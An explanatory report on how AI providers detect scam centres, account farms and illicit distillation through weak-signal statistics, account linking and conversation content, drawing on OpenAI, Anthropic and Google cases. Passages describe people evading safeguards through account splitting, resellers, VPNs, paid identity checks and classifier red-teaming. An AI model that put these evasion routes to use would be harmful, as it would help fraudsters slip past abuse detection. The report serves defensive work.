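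The clearest published flag rate for real traffic comes from Anthropic's weapons classifiers. In a live trial, the system tested by Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of exchanges, down from 0.38% for an earlier version. Even if every flag were wrong, the system would mistakenly interrupt only one exchange in 2,000. The flag rate does not measure how many dangerous exchanges went undetected. The researchers investigated that separately by paying people to attack the system.

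None of these measurements gives the rate at which screening misses scam accounts or wrongly flags honest ones. They also don't show whether grouping and summarising conversations finds scammers that a classifier would miss.

Fraud detectors are also harder to test than weapons classifiers. A tester can ask a model for help with a weapon and see whether the classifier flags the request, because the request itself is harmful. A provider testing a fraud detector on wrong-number messages needs whole accounts whose owners it has already identified by other means. The test could include the Urdu-language accounts that OpenAI traced after Meta's tip, along with accounts belonging to real translators. The results would still overstate the detector's accuracy if the scammers who get reported are also the easiest to detect.

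## Why many weak signals can outweigh one message

A friendly wrong-number message, a day-old account and a habit of switching between two languages are each weak evidence of fraud. Several such facts together can still be strong evidence, and a short calculation shows how many are needed.

### The calculation

The calculation starts from the base rate, the share of all accounts that are fraudulent. Each signal has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the signal is among fraudulent accounts than among others. If 60% of fraudulent accounts and 20% of other accounts keep switching between two languages, that signal's likelihood ratio is 3.

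Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest when written with odds:

odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

A probability of 1 in 10,000 is the same as odds of 1 to 9,999. If the signals are independent, an investigator can multiply these odds by each signal's likelihood ratio in turn. Independent here means that among fraudulent accounts, and separately among honest ones, having one signal does not change an account's chance of having another.

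In this invented example, one account in 10,000 is fraudulent and every signal has a likelihood ratio of 3.

| Independent signals | Odds multiplied by | Probability of fraud |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 9 | 0.09% |
| 4 | 81 | 0.8% |
| 6 | 729 | 7% |
| 8 | 6,561 | 40% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 86% |

The account is still very probably honest after six signals but very probably fraudulent after ten, even though the last four are no stronger than the first six.

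Investigators also have to count the signals an account lacks. In the language example, 40% of fraudulent accounts and 80% of others don't switch between languages, so the absence of switching halves the odds of fraud. An account that shows seven of the ten signals and lacks three has only about a 2.7% probability of being fraudulent.

The result depends heavily on the base rate. One in 10,000 is realistic for some kinds of fraud. About 0.01% of card payments in Cyprus were fraudulent in 2024, according to Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025). Other kinds of abuse are much more common. In Every's *How Stripe Is Building for an Agent-native World*, the payment company Stripe attributes about 7% of sign-ups at its AI customers to people who repeatedly open accounts to collect free credits. From a base rate of 7%, three signals are enough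 to raise the probability of abuse to 67%. Stripe's sales page *Abuse prevention* gives a figure of one in six registrations, but that includes all bad actors the company already knows. Neither figure estimates how many accounts belong to scammers.

### Where the calculation breaks down

Signals often overlap. Someone who opens throwaway accounts will probably have a new account, a random email address and a prepaid card, all for the same reason. If ten signals overlap so much that they provide only as much evidence as four independent ones, the probability of fraud falls from 86% to about 0.8%. Messages in a long conversation history can overlap in the same way. If a translator has a dating site as a client, thirty translated flirtations all have the same innocent cause, so they are not thirty separate pieces of evidence.

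A scammer can also divide ten signals among five accounts, two to each, so that each account has a fraud probability of only about 0.09%. An investigator who links the five accounts can combine the signals and get back to 86%. But if the accounts belong to unrelated people in the same office, that figure is wrong, because no one person produced all ten signals.

This kind of splitting happens on a large scale. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a paper on copying AI models by collecting their answers, mentions a campaign that relayed almost 300,000 customer requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 56 each. It also cites a test that looked for suspicious questions and identified only 12–31% of the accounts in a campaign. The test rarely flagged an account wrongly, but it missed the others because they had asked nothing suspicious.

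*Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse* (Guo, Hu and Zhang, 2026) directly measured the effect of splitting by inserting fake ratings into real Amazon review histories. The method first checks whether a product's ratings in some period look distorted, regardless of who posted them. It then adds that distortion to the score of every account that rated the product in that period.

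The researchers kept the fake ratings the same and changed only how many of them each invented account posted. With the least reuse, a manipulating account had a 50% chance of scoring higher than an honest one. That chance rose to almost 80% as they reused accounts more. Reuse gave the method more chances to detect the same account where something was wrong. It was not suspicious in itself, since honest customers also post many reviews.

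The choice of comparison group can cause even larger errors than splitting. Suppose that 1,000 of every million accounts belong to professional translators, who show each signal as often as scammers do. Translators are such a small share of honest users that each signal is still almost exactly three times as common among scammers as among everyone else. But at the invented base rate of 100 scammers per million accounts, translators outnumber scammers ten to one. Because the signals cannot distinguish the two groups, even an account that shows all ten has at most a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of belonging to a scammer.

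A provider therefore needs to measure each signal against the honest users who most resemble scammers. It may then find that a few kinds of request, which honest people seldom make, can each outweigh many weak signals. Suppose that asking for help to press a stranger for a deposit is thirty times as common among scammers as among translators. That request alone would raise the odds that a user is a scammer from 1:10 to 3:1, a probability of 75%.

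### Where to set the threshold

A provider must also decide how much evidence is enough for a ban. The next table applies the invented example to a million accounts, of which 100 are fraudulent. Each of the ten signals appears in 60% of fraudulent accounts and 20% of honest ones, and there is no special group of translators.

| Signals required for a ban | Fraudulent accounts banned | Honest accounts banned | Share of bans that are correct |
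| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 10 | Fewer than 1 | Fewer than 1 | 86% |
| At least 9 | 5 | 4 | 52% |
| At least 8 | 17 | 78 | 18% |
| At least 7 | 38 | 864 | 4% |
| At least 6 | 63 | 6,369 | 1% |

The 86% figure applies only to accounts with all ten signals. Most fraudulent accounts have fewer, so a provider that waited for all ten before banning an account would miss almost every scammer. If it banned accounts with seven, it would ban more than twenty honest users for each scammer.

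With more independent signals, the provider can catch more scammers and also ban fewer honest users, which it cannot do by changing the threshold on the original ten. With twenty signals of the same strength and a threshold of thirteen, it would catch about 42 of the 100 scammers and ban about 15 honest users.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) makes a similar argument about software that detects break-ins to computer systems. It concludes that the false alarm rate limits such software, because so many innocent events can trigger alarms. In the example, even a detector that correctly classifies 99.9% of fraudulent accounts and 99.9% of honest ones would flag about 1,000 honest accounts along with the 100 fraudulent ones.

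A provider has options between banning an account and doing nothing. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same problem, that acting on every alarm is costly but ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for responding to alarms. Waiting is risky with fraud because the scammer can keep writing to victims while the provider collects evidence. A less severe response, such as human review, can have a much lower threshold than a ban, as long as there are enough reviewers.

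### What social networks and payment companies have measured

Social networks faced this problem years before AI providers did, and Facebook has published some of the most detailed results. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, describe SynchroTrap, which looks for accounts that do the same things at about the same time:

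1. It records each action with its time and either its target, such as a page the user liked, or its source, such as a network address.
2. It matches two users' actions if they share that target or source and happen within a set period, such as an hour.
3. It divides the number of matching actions by the total number of different actions the two users took, which gives a similarity between 0 and 1.
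4. It joins sufficiently similar users into groups and discards the small groups.

One account liking a popular page is a very weak signal, but hundreds of accounts liking the same twenty pages in the same hours is hard to explain by chance. In August 2013, the detection system SynchroTrap found more than two million accounts in 1,156 campaigns on Facebook and Instagram. Facebook's security staff checked random samples and confirmed that at least 99% of the sampled accounts were malicious. The company's other methods had missed about 1.9 million of the accounts SynchroTrap found.

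That precision (the share of flagged accounts that really are malicious) came partly from a cautious threshold. Facebook ignored groups of fewer than 200 accounts, so it would have missed a scam team with twelve accounts. Attackers could also evade detection by spreading their actions over more hours or more network addresses, although Cao and colleagues argue that this raises attackers' costs and limits how much they can do. The researchers don't estimate how many malicious accounts SynchroTrap missed.

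*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) later tested detectors on Facebook accounts that had already passed the company's early checks. A model that used only an account's own features, such as its number of friends, never reached 95% precision. The paper's system, DEC, also used features of connected people, groups and devices, more than 20,000 in all, and caught half of the abusive accounts at 95% precision. A spammer can easily control how many friend requests an account sends, but has less control over how many its friends send.

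DEC's 95% precision cannot be assumed to hold on a service where fraud is rare. The test set contained equal numbers of abusive and honest accounts, so if the researchers calculated precision directly from it, DEC was 19 times as likely to flag an abusive account as an honest one. At that ratio, if one account in 10,000 were fraudulent, only about one flag in 500 would be correct. Facebook had a much higher base rate and presumably used a stricter threshold in practice, because precision stayed above 97% during a month of live use. Over that month, abusive accounts averaged 3.8% of the total, compared with an estimated 5.2% without DEC.

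Payment companies can group accounts by where the money goes. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (He and Loh, 2026) examines fraud at Grab, a ride-hailing company in Southeast Asia. Fraudsters opened thousands of accounts, booked fake trips with drivers who were part of the scheme, and paid for them with promotional discounts. Using a discount is a very weak signal of fraud. On one day, banning everyone who used one would have affected more than 20,000 users, only about 16% of whom were fraudsters.

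The researchers therefore looked for drivers with an unusually high share of discounted trips. A driver with only two trips, both discounted, could look suspicious by chance, so they first added imaginary trips to each driver's record, with the same share of discounted trips as the company overall. They then scored each driver by how far the adjusted share exceeded the company-wide share, giving more weight to drivers with many trips, and flagged the passengers of the highest-scoring drivers.

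| Minimum driver score | Drivers flagged | Users flagged | Confirmed fraudsters among them | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 157 | 3,956 | 3,329 | 84% |
| 10 | 84 | 3,650 | 3,322 | 91% |
| 40 | 59 | 3,196 | 2,994 | 94% |

One further signal with a likelihood ratio of about 50 would produce the same rise from 16% to 91%. Grab's reviewers had confirmed 3,337 fraudsters in all, so the table also gives a real example of the trade-off between missed fraud and false positives. Raising the minimum score from 10 to 40 avoided flagging 126 users whom the reviewers had not confirmed as fraudsters, but missed 328 more confirmed fraudsters.

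He and Loh set the threshold above the highest scores they saw in quiet periods. They do not convert the scores into probabilities, because the fraudsters' signals are far from independent. The formula may matter less than the grouping. When they reanalysed the data, simply counting discounted trips picked out the same drivers at the strictest threshold. Counting did much worse in a test with artificial attacks on Amazon review data, where large honest sellers also had high counts.

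Broader grouping can also find more fraud. Liu (2025), in *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation*, analysed 25 million accounts at a payment platform. The method first merged accounts with strong links, such as the same bank card, then grouped the merged accounts using weaker links, such as a shared device. It found roughly twice the share of known fraudulent accounts that strong links alone did. Liu describes the precision as high but gives no figure.

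AI providers have less to work with than any of these companies. ChatGPT users don't befriend one another or like the same pages, and OpenAI rarely sees the payments. The closest equivalent to Grab's drivers may be the company names that scammers reuse, as in the Wrong Number case. A provider could check which accounts that mention such a name also translate messages in both directions all day. Few people who only want to know whether the company is genuine would do that.

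## What sign-up, payment and network data reveal

AI providers hold some of the account data that helped Facebook and the payment companies, such as payment cards and network addresses. Anthropic also requires a phone number from a supported country, according to its *Verify your phone number*. OpenAI occasionally asks for a government ID, according to its *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?*

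This data shows how someone got access to the model, but reveals much less about what they did with it.

### The signals and who else shows them

Most of the signals below appear in threat reports. Two involve tools that hide a user's location. A VPN sends traffic through another computer, so the AI developer sees that computer's address instead of the user's. A residential proxy does the same through a home internet connection, so the traffic appears to come from an ordinary household.

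| Signal | What it may suggest | Innocent people who share it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Throwaway or machine-generated email address | Someone opening many accounts, or expecting to lose this one | People who use a separate address for each service to avoid spam |
| Virtual card | Someone hiding who pays | Customers whose banks issue such cards for safer online shopping |
| Stolen card | Theft | Very few, though a cardholder who disputes a forgotten subscription may look like a victim of theft |
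| Network address shared by several accounts | One operator | Families, offices, universities, mobile phone customers |
| VPN or residential proxy | A false location | Remote workers, travellers, people avoiding censorship |
| Activity during another country's working day | A false location | Night workers, freelancers with foreign clients |
| Prompt language that does not fit the claimed location | A false location | Migrants, translators, language students |
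| Many new accounts at once | An account farm | A class or company that has just started using the service |

OpenAI's most detailed examples come from hacking and espionage. In one, a Russian-speaking hacker signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for a single conversation about one small improvement to a malicious program, and then abandoned it. A programmer who cares about privacy might use a temporary address once, but probably wouldn't open a new account for every bug. OpenAI says it found the hacker through its large-scale detection of hacking, but doesn't disclose whether the addresses or the code led to the discovery.

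OpenAI used activity hours and language to help locate a group that was drafting emails to US officials and policy analysts. The group presented the emails as coming from a consultancy in Hong Kong, but OpenAI concluded that the users were probably in mainland China. They were mostly active during mainland business hours, connected through VPNs, and wrote their prompts in the simplified characters common on the mainland rather than the traditional ones typically used in Hong Kong. None of these signals is strong alone. Hong Kong and Beijing are in the same time zone, and many people from the mainland work in Hong Kong.

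Prompt language is not strictly metadata, because the provider gets it from what users type. In this case, the claimed location also came from the text of the emails the users drafted.

Working hours would not help with the wrong-number message, because a scammer in Poipet, Cambodia, and the man in Jakarta are in the same time zone and would be at their phones at the same times of day.

A provider's own rules can also make a signal less useful. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so the people behind a Russian influence operation in Latin America used VPNs, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). A student in Moscow who wants help with an essay also has to hide her location, so VPN use does almost nothing to distinguish propagandists from students among users in Russia.

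OpenAI discloses much less metadata in its scam cases. It judged that Date Bait and the fake law firms "very likely originated in Cambodia", but cited no network addresses, payments or hours of activity. The most specific clue it gives for Date Bait comes from the conversations, in which a few users said they were scam workers in Cambodia. OpenAI may well have had technical evidence that it did not publish.

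### Linking accounts

Investigators link accounts by the details they share, and a rare detail is stronger evidence than a common one. Suppose they start with the wrong-number scammer's account and find twelve others that use the same payment card. The thirteen accounts log in from two network addresses. One is a home connection that only two other accounts use, and the other is a VPN server with 4,000 users. The two other accounts on the home connection are plausible suspects, but including everyone on the VPN server would add thousands of unrelated accounts.

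Accounts that share a payment card may still belong to different people, since a translation agency might pay for thirteen employees. But if one account stops working and another takes over its work within minutes, day after day, the same person or software is probably running both.

Accounts that share infrastructure may also belong to people doing different work. OpenAI banned accounts that used infrastructure related to two known Chinese hacking groups. Network data linked the accounts, but OpenAI's investigators needed the conversations to divide the activity into subsets according to what the users were doing. Some were researching organisations and technical topics, while others seemed to be setting up servers and writing software.

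Metadata can also point to the wrong person. Hackers who Anthropic suspects belong to the ShinyHunters group stole a company's API keys, the codes that let its software call a model. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. When a key is stolen, the account's sign-up and payment details can be genuine because they belong to the victim.

### One account, many users

The assumption that each account has one user is most often wrong with resellers. A reseller, known in China as a "transfer station", collects accounts in countries where the provider offers its service and puts them behind a single access point. Customers send their requests there, and software distributes the requests among the accounts. One customer's requests may therefore be spread across dozens of accounts, each of which also handles other customers' requests.

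The trade is large, though nobody has measured it well. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of a Beijing office building who said that six of its roughly 30 tenants sell access to US models. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* cites a report of tens of thousands of such businesses nationwide. Counts of relay servers differ widely, even within one source: *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) gives a figure of just over 10,800 as well as the 80,000 in its title.

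Most of the traffic through these accounts is probably ordinary work. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab, lists professors, students, tech workers and hobbyists among the customers, who can pay as little as 10% of the official price. Qian argues that Anthropic and the White House are wrong to describe proxies as something a few Chinese AI companies designed to copy US models. Resellers can also save customers' conversations and sell them, which may expose some customers to fraud.

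Other people don't know that they are using a reseller's account. According to Anthropic, the Chinese company Moonshot silently forwarded its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as coming from its own model, Kimi. These customers had not evaded any restriction, but in Anthropic's records their questions would have come from accounts with false registrations.

A scammer who buys access from a reseller is hard to isolate because the email address, card and network address all belong to the reseller. Linking accounts through these details leads only to the reseller's business. A provider would have to search the text of the requests for recurring names, scripts or system prompts to pick out the scammer's. The dating-app network also got its access through resellers.

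Identity checks help less than they might seem to, because a successful check shows only that a real person took part in opening the account, and that person may never use it. In *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*, Cheng interviewed a 24-year-old who opened an account and bought a subscription with an email address and card that brokers had supplied. She earned about a dollar and never learned who would use the account. A student who had recruited about 20 others said that some devices required a face check, and that the job ended if the check failed.

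The practice also creates a problem for genuine customers in Indonesia. If a provider starts treating new Indonesian accounts as suspicious, it will suspect the man in Jakarta before he has asked for his translation.

### Tracing fleets of accounts to an organisation

The best-documented example of tracing accounts to an organisation involves illicit distillation. Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which AI companies often do legitimately with their own models. Anthropic calls it illicit when a company covertly copies a model's abilities on a large scale without permission.

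Anthropic calls the accounts "fraudulent" because of how people obtained them, for example with false identities or stolen cards. The term doesn't refer to consumer fraud here, since nobody used the accounts to talk a victim into sending money.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 such accounts for more than 16 million exchanges. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent traffic in coordinated patterns, as if software were spreading the load among them. Anthropic then needed other evidence to name the organisations:

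- It matched request metadata from Moonshot's campaign to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.
- It compared the timing of MiniMax's campaign with the company's public product plans.
- In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Anthropic expresses high confidence in these findings, but has not published the metadata, so outsiders cannot check them.

In September 2026 Anthropic reported further campaigns. The last column gives averages calculated by dividing Anthropic's figures, on the assumption that all the exchanges in each row went through the accounts listed there.

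| Company | Accounts | Exchanges | Period | Average per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | Busiest day | About 850 |
| Zhipu | 273 | 770,609 | 10 days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 | 20 days | About 13 |
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 10 days | About 6 |

A simple limit on heavy use might catch Alibaba's accounts. Moonshot's accounts would look unremarkable individually, because many ordinary people send six requests a day. Their locations would not have stood out much either. Most of the accounts appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, and Singapore leads the world in Claude use per person, according to Qian.

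Alibaba's first pool, of nearly 5,000 accounts, combined residential proxies, disposable email addresses and virtual cards. When Anthropic banned it, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. Some of Alibaba's accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an account in the pool did not necessarily serve only one company's campaign. Anthropic therefore tries to attribute suspicious proxy traffic to an organisation instead of banning the accounts one at a time.

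Message content also played a large part here. In February, Anthropic gave the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst. The prompt looks harmless, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic could see the coordination in the metadata but had to compare the prompts to learn what the accounts were for.

Scam groups would be harder to trace in this way because they do not publish product plans or staff profiles. A team that mostly translates messages can also manage with a dozen accounts, which leave investigators far fewer shared addresses and cards to find than thousands of accounts would.

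### What Google discloses

Google gives little detail about account signals. The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a distillation campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, which Google's systems recognised in real time, but does not give the number of accounts or how Google linked them. Google repeatedly reports only that it disabled the "assets" associated with an attacker. It attributes some of the wider disruption to attackers' "operational security failures", which it does not specify but which may have included careless use of accounts or network addresses.

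The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how attackers get access using tools that automate registration, pool accounts from several providers and disguise the user's browser. Some users also exploit free trials to keep costs down. The report suggests that providers analyse network data associated with services that combine many accounts, but does not explain how. Its examples concern state-linked hackers, so they do not show whether Google uses such data to find romance or investment scammers.

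### Bans without a finding of fraud

A provider can ban an account without deciding whether its user has cheated anyone. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists four reasons for a ban: creating an account from an unsupported location, repeated misuse, breaching the terms of service and being under 18. When Anthropic detects signs of resale or access from an unsupported country, it can demand proof of identity and ban users who don't provide it.

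Rules on supported regions are useful when a user's purpose is unclear. In May 2026 Anthropic banned accounts whose users were redesigning toxins with Claude. The work might have led to painkillers or to weapons, and Anthropic's biology classifier had let most of it through. Anthropic banned the accounts for breaking its rules on supported regions, so it did not have to determine the research's purpose. The same rules allow it to ban anyone in an unsupported country, whether they are running scams or translating documents.

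Total bans are a poor measure of fraud detection. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, up from 1.45 million in the previous six months, according to the July and January editions of its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). Each total can include bans for misuse, breaches of the terms and access from unsupported regions, and Anthropic does not publish a separate figure for fraud.

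The nearly eightfold rise could reflect more scammers, a campaign against resellers, better detection or a change in how Anthropic counts. The distillation fleets explain little of it, because Anthropic's published figures for them total roughly 36,000 accounts, well under 1% of the bans in the first half of 2026. Some of those accounts may also fall outside that period.

Counting every ban as detected fraud would include students in Shanghai who bought cheap access to Claude, while counting only bans labelled as fraud would miss scammers banned for hiding their location. The provider may never have looked for victims in those cases, which would leave it with no scam to report to WhatsApp or a bank.

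## How scam centres are recognised from their daily work

A provider has to know how a scam works before it can warn other companies about it. Investigators usually infer this from the tasks that a group of accounts gives the model over days or weeks. In OpenAI's published cases, those tasks include conversations with victims and a good deal of office work that victims never see.

### Ping, zing and sting

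OpenAI introduced the terms ping, zing and sting for the three stages of a scam in June 2025, when it described a task scam it named Operation Wrong Number. It has since found the same stages in romance, investment and recovery scams.

| Stage | What the scammer does | Honest people who write similar text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ping | Contacts strangers through text messages, adverts or comments | Recruiters, marketers |
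| Zing | Stirs up attraction, excitement or fear | People flirting, sales staff, fundraisers |
| Sting | Gives the target a reason to pay | Anyone who sends invoices or collects deposits |

Each stage looks fairly ordinary alone, but the stages often contradict one another. In a task scam, the scammer promises wages in the ping and asks the worker for money in the sting. Job adverts and requests for deposits are both common, but an honest employer has little reason to charge staff a fee before paying them. The fake lawyers in OpenAI's recovery-scam case told victims they would charge nothing until they had recovered all the money, then demanded fees in advance. An investigator would need to read both messages to see the contradiction.

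The sequence does not identify the scammer, because a victim checking a whole conversation may paste in all three stages too.

Some scams take only one message. A text that threatens arrest over unpaid tax and demands payment today contains the ping, the zing and the sting. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) compared fast and slow scams using three filters that companies offer to software developers. They had a language model write 250 conversations of each type, and counted a conversation as flagged if a filter flagged any message in it.

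Meta's filter, Llama Guard 3, flagged 97.6% of the tax scams, which were short and threatening. It flagged only 2% of the week-long romance conversations, and for the wrong reasons. OpenAI's Moderation API flagged 18.8% of them, also for the wrong reasons. For example, it flagged the line "I'm rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment.

The romance conversations stopped before anyone asked for money, so the test cannot show whether the filters would have caught that request. OpenAI's investigators also have far more information than these filters do. But the results suggest that a provider checking messages one at a time would miss weeks of preparation.

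Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam centres, most of them trafficking survivors. The researchers describe a similar progression, which they call hook, line and sinker. Their interviews support OpenAI's pattern with accounts from people who saw the work from inside, whereas OpenAI saw mainly what scam workers typed into ChatGPT.

### Translating both sides of a conversation

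The users in Operation Wrong Number mostly translated both sides of conversations to and from Chinese. The other languages were mainly English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole.

Someone who translates in both directions is probably taking part in a conversation, or interpreting for someone who is. That alone does not make the user a scammer, since a Kinyarwanda speaker who has received a job offer in English might translate the recruiter's messages and their own replies. However, a job seeker would have little reason to hold such conversations in six languages, always about the same few employers.

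Public reports had already described two of these employers, Hyesung Advertising and Lightning Shared Scooter Co, as suspected task scams. OpenAI did not verify what the companies really were, but it found that Chinese-speaking ChatGPT users, probably in Cambodia, were writing messages in the companies' names.

The offers were also implausibly generous. The scammers promised more than $5 for liking one TikTok video, while OpenAI's investigators found sellers charging less than $10 for 1,000 likes. The scammers' rate was therefore more than 500 times the market price. Targets could have checked this as easily as OpenAI did.

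Unsolicited messages were a minority of what the network produced. One text message, which reached an OpenAI investigator, went to an apparently random set of UK mobile numbers, and another went to eight phone numbers at once. People who replied went first to WhatsApp and then to a "mentor" on Telegram.

The scammers do not appear to have used ChatGPT to write their first WhatsApp messages. These were greetings that suited any target, so the scammers could paste the same text each time. They had more use for a model once a target wrote something that needed an individual answer. A provider may therefore see little of the opening, the part of the scam the public knows best, and much more of what follows.

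In this case, the scammers showed targets their growing "earnings", sometimes made a small real payment, and encouraged them to recruit others, even by hosting dinners. One user asked ChatGPT to write a conversation in which several invented people discussed what they had earned. The scammers demanded money as a deposit of up to several hundred dollars, a "handling fee", or a purchase of cryptocurrency to send to an unnamed "merchant".

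Some targets later asked for refunds, which is good evidence that they had paid. Others defended the companies on social media, and OpenAI judged them to be genuine users. An investigator who looked only for complaints could find this praise and conclude that the business was real.

OpenAI says it recognised the three-stage pattern by combining what it saw on ChatGPT with outside evidence. The conversations were central to the case, but it is unclear how much of the pattern OpenAI could have reconstructed from them alone.

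### The scammers' own paperwork

Operation Date Bait, which OpenAI reported in February 2026, left a much fuller record of how a scam business runs. The network consisted of a group of ChatGPT accounts and one API customer, whose software called OpenAI's models automatically. It advertised a high-end dating and escort service called Klub Romantis to Indonesian men, using keywords such as "golf", "yachts" and "fine dining".

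The adverts led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. It offered a menu of women and types of relationship, then sent each man to Telegram with a promotional code. There, human staff and automated replies continued the flirtation and introduced two fake dating platforms, LoveCode and SexAction. A feed of announcements congratulated invented customers on their prizes.

Next, a "mentor" gave the man a series of "missions", each costing more than the last. He might have to buy a VIP card, support a chosen woman in a competition or pay a hotel deposit. Finally, the scammers invented one more charge to try to collect the largest payment, which they called the "kill". In one letter, they demanded 20.5 million rupiah to correct a fictitious data-processing error and promised a "bonus" of almost 40 million in return. OpenAI gives the amount demanded as $12,000, but it was worth about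 $1,200 at early 2026 exchange rates.

Once the scammers thought they had got as much money as they could from a victim, they blocked him on Telegram and marked his case as closed.

The network also used ChatGPT to write daily reports on its victims. One report listed each victim's identity, status, assigned staff and "kill" value in rupiah, which was the scammers' estimate of how much to demand at the end. Other users tracked the performance of departments called Lead Generation, Reception Team and Supervisor Team. They also translated messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers, and asked for help with the group's accounts and website.

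Much of this resembles an ordinary sales office. Honest companies also have lead-generation teams and estimate what each customer is worth, and OpenAI compares the operation to a cold-outreach sales programme. The scam centre differs in its final figure, an estimate of how much the staff can take from a man before blocking him.

A daily report listing victims, payments and staff assignments could show whether a user works for a scam centre, which a wrong-number message alone cannot. The man in Jakarta would have no list of other victims. A novelist might invent one report, but would be unlikely to update it every day with new payments and staff assignments. A translator might receive one from a client, but would struggle to believe that the client ran a normal dating agency.

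One of the users who identified themselves as scam workers gave "scammer" as an occupation when asking ChatGPT for tax advice. This admission is weaker evidence than the reports. The user could have been joking, and a law student might ask the same question, since the United States, for example, taxes illegal income. The admission is convincing mainly because the account belonged to a network that was already producing scam messages and victim lists.

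According to OpenAI, users at a scam centre that was probably in Myanmar relied on ChatGPT for routine administration. They organised work schedules, drafted internal announcements, assigned desks and dormitory places, and managed financial accounts. They also produced material for the scams, and some asked about the criminal penalties for running online scams.

A dormitory list is poor evidence of fraud by itself, because mines, factories and cruise ships also house their workers. Together with scam scripts, it suggests a large workplace with live-in staff and helps rule out a lone fraudster. OpenAI describes this case in a single paragraph and does not say whether the same accounts handled the dormitories and the scams. If they were different accounts, the conclusion that they belonged to one operation would depend heavily on how OpenAI had linked them.

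Dormitory lists, like the records of workers' debts in the Poipet case, can also be a sign that the centre is holding its staff against their will. A question about criminal penalties might come from a manager weighing the risks or from a trafficked worker afraid to go to the police.

Insiders' accounts help explain these records. The insiders told Gressel and colleagues that centres provided food and lodging, ran human resources departments and set strict quotas. The researchers also mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar. About 87% of its staff found targets and built their trust, while the other 13% managed the division, took the money, laundered it or ran the technology. Organisations of that size need rotas, seating plans and progress reports, and scam centre staff seem to use ChatGPT to write them, as other office workers do.

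### Checking the scammers' claims

The fake law firms and the fake FBI complaint centre belonged to a network that OpenAI named Operation False Witness. OpenAI does not mention any staff lists or internal reports in its description of the network. The users mostly translated messages to and from their targets, sometimes asking for a reply in "American English" or in the style of a lawyer. A real lawyer whose first language is not English could easily make the same requests.

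Some scammers also used ChatGPT to forge attorney registration records and bar association membership cards, including one for the New York State Bar Association. They wrote confidentiality agreements, apparently to stop victims from asking anyone else for advice. In other messages, they claimed that the International Criminal Court was supervising their work. That court tries people for crimes such as genocide and does not supervise law firms that recover money.

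Claims of this kind are useful to investigators because they can check them. OpenAI looked at the supposed firms outside ChatGPT and found several problems:

- There was no evidence that state bars had licensed them.
- Their street addresses did not appear to exist.
- Their web domains did not suit law firms.
- They told clients to contact lawyers through messaging apps.
- The profile pictures of some "attorneys" apparently came from social media or from an AI image generator.

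Some of these problems are more serious than others. A small, honest firm may have an odd web address or talk to clients on WhatsApp. It is hard to excuse an address that does not exist or the lack of a licence, which lawyers need to practise. On the fake FBI website, the complaint button led to a Telegram account, which would be very difficult to explain innocently.

Investigators could not tell from the firms' websites which accounts to ban, so they needed the ChatGPT conversations to connect particular accounts to the firms. They also needed the outside checks to establish that the firms were fraudulent, because the conversations alone could have come from people working for a real firm.

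This method works only when scammers make claims that investigators can check against public records. A law firm, for example, should have a licence and an office. The stranger in a wrong-number message usually gives only a first name and a few hobbies, so there is little to look up.

### What kind of evidence each case had

The table sorts the evidence that OpenAI published. Investigators may have had more.

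| Case | Messages and documents for victims | Internal business records | Repeated workflow | Checks outside ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong Number | Job offers, earnings claims, demands for deposits | None reported | Two-way translation in six languages, with recurring company names | Text to an investigator, public reports, the price of TikTok likes |
| Date Bait | Adverts, flirtation, paid "missions", invented fees | Victim reports with "kill" values, staff performance, accounts | Handover from receptionist to mentor, then a final demand | Public reporting on scam centres in Cambodia |
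| False Witness | Messages written as lawyers, forged bar cards | None reported | Two-way translation, the same "attorneys" at several firms | Licences, addresses, websites, public alerts |
| Myanmar centre | Scam material, with no details | Schedules, desk and dormitory lists, accounts | None described | None reported |

OpenAI does not say which evidence it considered decisive. In Date Bait, the victim reports look strongest because they set out the plan to take as much as possible from each man. In the Myanmar case, nearly all the published detail is administrative. False Witness relied on forged documents and on checks of the firms the documents supported. In Wrong Number, the most important evidence was probably the large number of conversations with victims about the same employers.

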